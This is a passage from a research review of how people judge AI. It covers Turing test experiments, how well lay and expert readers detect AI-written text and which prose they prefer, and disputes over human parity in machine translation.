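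After exclusions there were 37 games of each kind. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of the computer games (97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 100%). They were right in only 16 of the man–woman games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. One sentence in the results section swaps the two percentages. This must be a slip, because according to the abstract only one participant misidentified the model, and the paper's regression estimates also yield 97% for the computer game.

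The median computer game lasted about 12 minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other studies found that models pass. Their own data do little to support this. They had no five-minute condition for comparison, and the judges were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. In a regression covering both kinds of game, length did not predict whether the verdict was right.

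That null result is weaker than it seems, because the computer games contained only one error, which left almost nothing for conversation length to predict. The result mostly reflects the man–woman games, where interrogators talked for a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as in the computer games, and still did no better than chance. They probably kept talking because they were unsure, and the extra conversation didn't resolve their uncertainty.

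A more likely explanation for the 97% is that this machine was easy to spot. GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, was prompted to pose as a student at Canterbury, answer formally in no more than two sentences, seldom ask a question back, and make frequent grammatical errors. Formal prose with deliberate mistakes is an odd combination, and very different from the slangy persona that helped GPT-4.5. The model was also prompted to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing. A language model cannot do this on its own, so unless the chat software added a delay, quick replies may have revealed that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, with only five minutes, spotted GPT-4o without a persona in almost four out of five games.

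*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes games played in Finland in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. The judges were right about half the time. This suggests that Temtsin and colleagues' result, also obtained without a time limit, doesn't extend to other language models. Temtsin and colleagues think it may, because they believe progress has become incremental.

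The 36 participants, recruited through a database at Tampere University, played over the internet in Finnish. Each was a judge and a witness at the same time, switching between the roles on one screen. A judge typed a question, saw a person's answer and the model's answer together, picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three such rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. The reward was a chance to win one of four €50 gift cards.

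Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a prediction that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the formal written one. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt, since if they had written one themselves, success might have reflected their skill as much as the model's. The resulting prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, hesitates, forgets details and avoids sounding too balanced or analytical. They added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, so that judges could not use length as a clue.

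Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, meaning the judge chose the lowest confidence rating. Segersven and Henttonen score a right verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0. The average score was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is 0.97/√36, or 0.16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36. This interval corresponds to an accuracy of 35% to 68% if an undecided verdict counts as half right.

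The Finnish result thus rules out accuracy near 97%, but judges may still be able to identify the human two times out of three. Like Jones and Bergen, Segersven and Henttonen count a model as passing if judges' accuracy is not significantly different from chance. With 36 clear verdicts and their statistical test, the model would have failed only if judges had been right in at least 24 games (67%).

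The Finnish participants' games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked a median of only five questions. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators sent each witness about four messages. Removing the time limit added very little interrogation because the Finnish participants spent part of their time answering someone else's questions and waiting for replies.

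### Why the Finnish judges were at chance

Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 rounds by the main basis of the judge's decision. In the 58 rounds decided mainly on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, judges gave about 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones. In the other 120 rounds, they gave about 16 more right verdicts than wrong ones. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the overall result looks like chance even though the judges weren't simply guessing.

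Colloquial Finnish misled judges the most. Sixteen judges mentioned it as a sign of a human writer, across 23 rounds. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Excluding the undecided rounds, judges who mentioned this shortcut cue correctly identified the human 12% of the time.

In one round that Segersven and Henttonen present as typical, a judge asked what advice each witness would give their ten-year-old self. One gave general advice not to worry about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as human, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb form and ignoring what either answer said.

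In older experiments of this kind, people posed as members of a social group they did not belong to, and judges were most accurate when they relied on language. The Finnish judges followed the same rule, which was reasonable but no longer works when the impostor is a language model. Most people who registered used such models at least monthly, so they had presumably seen plenty of machine-written text, though perhaps mainly in the polite style of an assistant.

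Judges did better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and routines. Those verdicts were right slightly more often than wrong. Verdicts based on what judges knew about the limits of language models were the most accurate, but there were only 24 of them and their advantage over chance was not quite statistically significant. These categories are approximate, since the two researchers who sorted the verdicts initially disagreed about 39% of the rounds.

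Judges who looked for signs of a personal life at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though this was one of the better approaches. Giving more weight to confident judges could therefore make an evaluation less accurate.

Temtsin and colleagues observed that accuracy was nearer to 50% in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games than in their five-minute ones, and asked whether a longer game, or one with no time limit, would change the outcome. The Finnish games are the closest test of this with a recent model, and they showed no sign that time alone restores the judges' advantage; a judge with the wrong idea of how a machine writes can keep applying it throughout a longer game.

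### Asking questions or only reading the answers

An interrogator should have a large advantage over someone who reads the conversation afterwards, because the interrogator can follow up a suspicious reply, try a trick question, or notice how long an answer takes. If interrogators rarely do these things, readers should do almost as well.

In the first part of *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), 111 undergraduates played 616 games of up to five minutes. In each game, an interrogator talked to one witness and said whether it was a person or an AI. Another 50 people from the same population read 50 of the transcripts each, giving about four new verdicts per game. To keep the timing similar, the team ran half the games, then half the reading, then the remaining games and the remaining reading.

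Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Interrogators judged 60% of the AI witnesses and 29% of the humans to be machines, a gap of 31 percentage points. Readers judged 53% of the AI witnesses and 27% of the humans to be machines, a gap of 26 points.

Readers were clearly paying some attention, since they recognised ELIZA as a machine in 88% of cases. But when GPT-4o was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, they judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people.

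An earlier study from the same laboratory, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, found a much larger gap. Interrogators were right 64.8% of the time and readers only 48.6%. Interrogators' accuracy was nearly the same in both studies, so the gap was smaller in the later one because its readers were more accurate.

The readers in the earlier study were 109 psychology students, but the interrogators were recruited through social media. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and machines behave, so readers can make better use of questions from people like themselves. Agreement between readers and interrogators was 55% when they came from different populations and 68% when they came from the same one, which is consistent with this explanation. People who respond to an invitation to play such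 a game may also care more about winning than students who need course credit.

The two studies also used different transcripts and AI witnesses, so the population may not explain the whole change. But the later study makes the fairer comparison, and in it, being able to ask questions gave judges an advantage of about four percentage points.

The effect of transcript length in the earlier study was also misleading. Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, but Rathi and colleagues suspect this was because interrogators ended games early once a witness had given itself away, as they could in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, which left the obvious clues in the short transcripts. Comparisons by transcript length have the same problem in the New Zealand games.

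The gap between interrogators and readers may be small because questioning no longer exposes these models, or because the interrogators didn't know what to ask. Rathi and colleagues consider both explanations possible. If the second is right, interrogators need training in how to question a witness. Telling the two apart would require judges who are known to be good at questioning.

### Proposals for stricter tests

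In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Lewandowski and colleagues describe the Turing Game, an online Turing test with no time limit. Two people and one AI share a chat, and each person tries to work out which of the other two is the machine. The humans win only if both are right. If both guessed at random, they would win 25% of games. In practice, they won 76% of the games that had a clear winner.

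Every player has a score, which is roughly:

S = (wins + 11) / (losses + 11)

A player's score is based mainly on their last 100 games. A newcomer starts at 1, and a player with 20 wins and 5 losses scores 31/16, or 1.94. When Lewandowski and colleagues rate a bot, they weight each game by (S₁ − 1) × (S₂ − 1), where S₁ and S₂ are the two players' scores, and gradually discount older games. A game gets no weight if either score is 1 or lower, and the most weight if both are high. This weighting lowered one bot's win rate from 25% to 12%.

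If a bot wins half as often against strong players, an average over all players understates what people can do. However, the figures are preliminary and based on few games. Players also gave up in about a quarter of all games, and if those were the difficult ones, the 76% is too high. Lewandowski and colleagues found that accuracy reached about 80% after two or three minutes and then levelled off. Players decided when to vote, so this does not show how accurate they would be if they had to continue.

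Rahimov and colleagues propose going further, with interrogators experienced in detecting language models and human witnesses who are experts in a field such as software engineering. Both sides could use the internet and other AI systems, and the tasks would include writing code, interpreting images and speaking. This would demand far more of the machine than casual conversation, but it remains a proposal. It also changes so many things that a failure would be hard to interpret, because the machine might be unable to pass for human or unable to do the work.

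Temtsin and colleagues mainly want more time and a different pass mark. They point out that under a fixed limit, a machine can use up the interrogator's time by sending long replies. They recommend booking the laboratory for at least 44 minutes per game if a study includes the man–woman game, which would have covered 97% of their trials, and about 23 minutes if it includes only computer games. Interrogators would still decide when to stop.

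The longest-standing proposal comes from a 2002 bet, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered that it would not. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which call for three judges, three human witnesses and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in one trial. By comparison, Jones and Bergen's interrogators divided five minutes between two witnesses.

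The computer must meet two conditions to pass. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. The second condition prevents a computer from passing merely because the judges call everyone human.

The rules are less strict about who judges. Each side of the bet names one member of a committee, those two choose a third, and the committee picks the judges. The judges don't have to be experts, and they aren't paid for being right. There are also only three of them. If a computer had a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently, it would fool at least two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. Each session includes at least three trials, but the published rules do not state how many the computer must pass.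 Kurzweil may also call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, so a computer could get more than one attempt.

The bet was still open in October 2025. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then put the chance of a pass at 85% on Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The median estimate on another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. Both forecasts predate the Finnish games and the published 15-minute replication.

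Other researchers would rather stop measuring AI by its resemblance to people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that calls for a fundamental rethink of how to evaluate progress in AI. According to the article, researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of artificial general intelligence.

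## Lay and expert readers of AI writing

When judges see only a finished text, their verdict depends on how closely they read and whether they know what to look for. Many experiments have found that readers identify AI writing at or near chance. Two papers from 2021 examined why, using models that are now very old.

### Crowd workers and a few minutes of training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 workers on Mechanical Turk five passages each. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes of at least 100 words, some written by people and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-2 or its larger successor, GPT-3. For $1.25, workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and gave a reason. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2 and 49.9%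 when they came from GPT-3.

With either model, the workers chose a "definitely" rating about half the time, so they did not behave as if they were guessing. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 of the responses about GPT-3 and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, while only 25% concerned the passage's content. Form is quick to check, so some workers were probably saving effort. But many also had an outdated idea of what a machine could write, and one expected AI to have terrible grammar. Checking the spelling more carefully would not improve the judgments of someone who believes that.

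Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new workers, using the GPT-3 passages:

| Training | What workers did first | Fee | Accuracy | AI passages caught | "Definitely" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1.25 | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | Read which features help and which mislead | $1.25 | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Examples | Judged three passages, then saw answers and explanations | $1.75 | 55% | 50% | 65% |
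| Comparison | Judged three human–AI pairs, then saw answers and explanations | $2.25 | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only the examples improved accuracy significantly, and only when Clark and colleagues pooled the three kinds of text. The examples also changed how workers read. The share of workers' reasons about content doubled to 50%, and the share about form fell to 33%. Workers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, with "definitely" ratings up by 14 percentage points and correct verdicts up by 5.

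A fourth training, which asked workers to rewrite the AI passages to sound more human, failed because workers would not put in the extra effort for the pay offered. Fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and Clark and colleagues rejected over half of the work.

Three practice passages may be too few. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other. Some readers were randomly assigned to learn the right answer after every pair. Without any advice on what to look for, they became significantly more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Readers who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most sure. Feedback may also have made the task more absorbing, so some of the gain could come from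 greater effort.

### How quickly crowd workers rate stories

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) measured effort more directly. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate stories of up to 150 words from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and a version of GPT-2 wrote the other 200. The workers earned $0.20 per story. Three English teachers each rated all 400 stories for $125, or about $0.31 per story.

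Mechanical Turk records how long each task takes, but it overstates the time because many workers open several tasks at once and do them in turn. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. According to the platform, one worker spent an average of six minutes per story. The corrected average was 22 seconds and the median was 13, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and in one experiment 72% did. Admitting only workers with 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate made little difference, probably because researchers rarely reject work.

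Average times hide this problem. Workers averaged 135 seconds on a human story, compared with 70 for teachers, because workers who pause between submissions raise the mean. The change in times on GPT-2's stories, which were often incoherent, is more informative. The teachers' average rose to 87 seconds as they tried to work out what the author could have meant, while the workers' average fell to 92.

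The ratings below list the scores for the human stories first and GPT-2's second. The ranges cover three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days.

| Judges | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Workers, both side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
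| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story rated GPT-2's stories about as highly as human ones. Haste explains some of this. When Karpinska and colleagues dropped the fast workers from one day's data, the coherence rating of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33. But workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side told them apart, even though they earned slightly less per story. On everything except grammar, the gap between their ratings of human and GPT-2 stories was about two-thirds as large as the gap in the teachers' ratings. Much of the first group's failure to tell the stories apart therefore came from having nothing to compare a story with.

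The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two. The teachers also came from the researchers' personal networks, which may have made them more careful. However, the researchers also hired three teachers on the freelancing site Upwork for $175 each, and they too rated the human stories higher than the AI ones on everything but grammar.

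Readers may improve with practice during a session and then tire. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that accuracy on news items rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the items came from AI models, so readers who merely grew more suspicious would seem to improve. The totals are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants who judged at least five items each would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318.

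### Readers who write with language models

The best evidence that some people can recognise AI writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired native English speakers on Upwork to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote the other half, matching each to the title, subtitle and approximate length of one of the published articles.

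Judges earned $2 per article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages they relied on and wrote a paragraph explaining their verdict. Russell and colleagues required the explanations partly to make sure judges read the articles, since workers in the 2021 story experiments had often skimmed. The researchers never told judges which verdicts were right.

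Five people with varied backgrounds judged a first batch of 60 articles, some written by humans and the rest by GPT-4o. Four of them either did not use language models or used them only for things other than writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. Together, these five "experts" caught 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones.

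The experts went on to judge four more batches of 60 articles:

| AI writer | Caught by the average expert | Human articles wrongly flagged | Caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 74% | 7% | 100% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, an AI article that it labeled as human. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tried, only the one from the company Pangram was about as accurate.

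Paraphrasing the AI text did not prevent detection. To "humanize" the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. The experts still identified every one of these articles by majority vote, but they were less confident.

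One expert, Annotator 3, caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the humanized ones. This expert had begun to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used all of them. Annotator 3 mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, but in 83% of those for the last. The expert was using informal language as a shortcut, as did the interrogators in the Turing tests who took a slangy machine for a person.

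Annotator 2, an expert who had never used Claude, relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. In the Claude batch, this annotator caught only 80% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. But three other experts who were new to Claude caught at least 97% of the AI articles, so knowledge of one model often carries over to another.

The vote hides these failures, because it stays right as long as three of the five experts are. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right with probability:

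10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Averaged over all 300 articles, an individual expert was right about 91% of the time. If experts' errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 99.4% of the time. That is about two errors in 300 articles, close to the one that occurred. Errors may have been nearly independent because the experts looked for different things. One noticed that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural. Voting would do little for the inexperienced judges, who were individually right about 52% of the time, because a majority vote of five would raise that only to 54%.

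### Practice or effort

Greater effort is unlikely to explain most of the experts' advantage. Both groups judged the same first batch for the same fee, and both had to highlight evidence and write a paragraph about every article. The inexperienced judges also did not seem to be giving up, since their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts.

The lay readers' explanations suggest that they looked closely at the wrong things. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They attributed neutral prose to AI, so they flagged many journalists' articles as AI-generated. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, but the human articles contained more.

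People who write with a language model read a lot of text they know is machine-written. This resembles the feedback that helped Milička and colleagues' readers, and it may be how the experts learned to recognise AI writing. General expertise in a subject does not provide this feedback. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI passages and 64% of human ones in academic prose. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey of peer reviewers in human–computer interaction who could not identify the authorship of abstracts significantly better than chance.

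Russell and colleagues did not assign anyone to use language models, though, so other differences could have contributed to the experts' accuracy. These experts used the models for jobs such as editing and copywriting, and people who edit for a living may be unusually attentive readers. Frequent use alone may not be enough, since it had no consistent effect on accuracy in Jones and Bergen's live conversations.

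The sample is also tiny. The researchers chose the first expert because of that person's score, so only the other four test whether experience predicts accuracy. All four passed, which would be surprising if experience made no difference, but four people are too few to tell us much about how many frequent users could do the same. Each batch contained equal numbers of human and AI articles from professionally edited publications, so the results may not hold for student essays or social media posts.

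### Who prefers AI prose

Lay and expert readers may also disagree about how good a text is, regardless of who wrote it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, along with 20 samples of each author's work.

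The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. They saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer in style to a real excerpt by the author. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, with a separate model for each, and repeated the comparisons.

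Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. They divide the odds that a judge picks the AI excerpt by the odds that a judge picks the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI, then:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality looks like a preference of almost eight to one for human prose. It actually means that they chose the AI about 27% of the time, so the preference was less than three to one. The paper gives choice probabilities for the fine-tuned models, and they fit this formula. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives the share of choices that went to the AI:

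| AI excerpts | Experts, quality | Lay readers, quality | Experts, style | Lay readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, experts judged the human excerpts to be of higher quality, while lay readers slightly favored the AI excerpts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the experts' choices would score the average AI excerpt about 1.0 below its human rival, and one trained on the lay readers' choices would score it about 0.3 above. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts.

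*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second analysis of the experiment, used 131 lay judges and decided each pair by majority vote. By that count, the experts' reversal looks sharper, from choosing human writing in 82.7% of cases to choosing AI writing in 62%.

Part of the original disagreement came from the experts' dislike of typical AI prose. The more confidently Pangram's detector classified a prompted excerpt as AI, the less often experts chose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Lay readers were much less sensitive to the features of AI prose. Fine-tuning removed most of these features, so Pangram classified only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts as AI, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. The experts' aversion also largely disappeared.

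Effort could still explain some of the difference between the groups. Experts earned $7.50 for each quality comparison and $10 for each style comparison, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. Everyone had to write two or three sentences of explanation, and the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the explanations. But the 30-second minimum was lenient, since two excerpts of 300 words take well over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

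Lay readers also barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this because tastes differ, although hurried reading would also produce low agreement. But neither random differences in taste nor guessing would push lay readers' choices towards the AI. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers mostly praised flow, clarity and ease of reading, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax. Ease of reading is quick to notice, so it is a convenient shortcut for judging quality, but many people also reasonably want it from a book.

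The experts' change of mind is easier to interpret. The same people made both sets of judgements at the same rates of pay, so a difference in effort cannot plausibly explain it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the experts, and many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing.

### Whether practised readers still succeed

No one appears to have published a repeat of Russell and colleagues' experiment with the models of 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews from September, still relies on their 2025 result as evidence that frequent users can recognise AI text.

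In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, including Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, tested whether language models could identify AI writing in 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The models' explanations also matched features that earlier researchers had found in AI writing. Recent AI text therefore still contains signs of its origin, some of which people could learn from a description. The results don't show that people notice these signs, since a model may combine many clues that are too faint for a human reader.

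Two findings suggest that human accuracy has fallen. The average expert's detection rate had already dropped from 93% with GPT-4o to 74% with humanized o1-pro, and fine-tuning a model on a single author's work hid almost all signs of AI from a leading detector. Anyone who hires practised readers now would need to test them on known texts from current models, because a reader can lose the skill as abruptly as Annotator 3 did and not notice.

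## Claims of human parity in translation and professional work

Lay and expert readers disagreed about the quality of literary prose, and there is a similar disagreement about the stronger claim that a machine does a professional's job equally well. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. Two other teams re-evaluated the same translations that year, and both found evidence that the human ones were better.

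### How Microsoft measured parity

Hassan and colleagues define parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations of the same test set. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish equivalence, which is also a problem with the Turing tests that treated a tie as a pass.

The test set came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition called a shared task. The judges, who were bilingual crowd workers, saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them.

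Each of the six rounds of rating had 15 workers. A worker gave at least 280 scores in about two hours, which allows at most 26 seconds per score. In three rounds on the same sentences, the best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a newly commissioned human translation averaged 68.5. Google Translate averaged 54.1, so the workers could tell a weaker translation from a stronger one.

The evaluations may still have been too imprecise to detect a small difference between the human and machine translations. Each round collected roughly 610 scores per system, which Hassan and colleagues converted to standard deviations. If the scores were independent, the 95% margin on a difference between two systems was 1.96 × √(2/610), or 0.11 standard deviations, which is about 2.4 points on the slider. The human translation led in all three rounds that used new sentences, by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 points, and even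 the 2.1-point lead counted as parity.

WMT raters usually saw single sentences in random order, and Hassan and colleagues followed this practice. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, give two reasons for it. The articles they sampled from averaged about eight sentences, so rating a whole article takes about eight times as much reading as rating one sentence. Most systems also translated each sentence separately, so any consistency between sentences was luck. Rating single sentences makes sense when comparing two machines, but it gives human translators no credit for reading the whole article.

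### Professional raters and whole articles

Läubli and colleagues hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience and paid them an average of $188.75 to rate 55 articles and 120 sentences. The translators saw the human and machine versions together and chose the better one or called a tie. Four judged accuracy against the Chinese text, while another four judged which version was better English without seeing the Chinese.

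| Question | What raters saw | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Professionals judging accuracy showed no significant preference when they read single sentences, so using experts was not enough to remove the finding of parity. When they read whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. The single-sentence result includes only two raters, because the other two had already seen some of the same text in the articles. Excluding ties, those two raters also chose the human version more often for articles (58%) than for sentences (46%), but their ratings alone are too little data to be conclusive (p ≈ 0.06, treating each rating as independent).

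Judges can find some translation errors only by reading the whole article. In one story about a phone app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Someone who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency, so a bonus for careful work would not have helped Microsoft's crowd workers find it.

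The results also depended on what raters were asked. Professionals judged the human translation to be better English even when they rated single sentences, but Hassan and colleagues had asked only about meaning.

Inattention is unlikely to explain these results. Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words of some translations, and raters rejected all but 6 of the 168 scrambled items. Yet agreement was low, with a kappa between 0.13 and 0.32. The raters had no guidelines on how serious each kind of error was, so attentive professionals could reasonably disagree.

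### Expertise and the original language

About half the sentences in the WMT test set were originally written in English. People had translated them into Chinese for the competition, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that this helped the system, because translated text tends to be simpler. On their measure, the sentences originally written in Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated ones.

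Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations. The raters worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. Toral and colleagues then used TrueSkill to convert the rankings into scores, which were higher for translations that won more comparisons.

| Raters | Original language | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
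|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | English | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| All five | Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Professionals | Chinese | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Researchers | Chinese | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals saw a wider gap than the researchers and agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because there were only two professionals and three researchers, and all the researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker.

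The evidence that the source text's original language matters is stronger. Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only sentences first written in Chinese, and the human translation was rated significantly better. The same crowd workers had still judged sentences in isolation, so changing the test material was enough to remove parity.

This fits poorly with one of Läubli and colleagues' results. All the articles in that study were first written in Chinese, yet the professional raters did not prefer the human translations for accuracy when they read single sentences. That result depends on two raters, one of whom leaned towards the machine translations, so the much larger set of crowd ratings is probably a better guide to the effect of the original language.

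Professional translators have an interest in finding machine translation inferior. Neither team told them which version was human, though they may sometimes have guessed. The professionals in Toral and colleagues' study did not always favour the human version. When the human translator described the makeover of a loft as that of a "factory building design", both professionals ranked Microsoft's version higher.

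Members of the two teams later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which added a second professional translation that the vendor had edited heavily to make the English fluent. Professionals reading whole articles preferred this second translation to the machine's on accuracy by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. The two human translations therefore differed more from each other than either did from the machine's, so a system could reach parity with one professional and not with another.

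In 2019, WMT changed its evaluation to use only text originally written in the source language and to let raters see the surrounding document. According to Läubli and colleagues, an English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 was rated significantly worse than human translation under the new setup.

### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators highlight each error in a translation, with the whole document available, and label its type and severity. These labels show what the judge noticed, which a slider score does not. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. Lower scores are better. A sentence with one mistranslated name and two awkward phrases would typically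 score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

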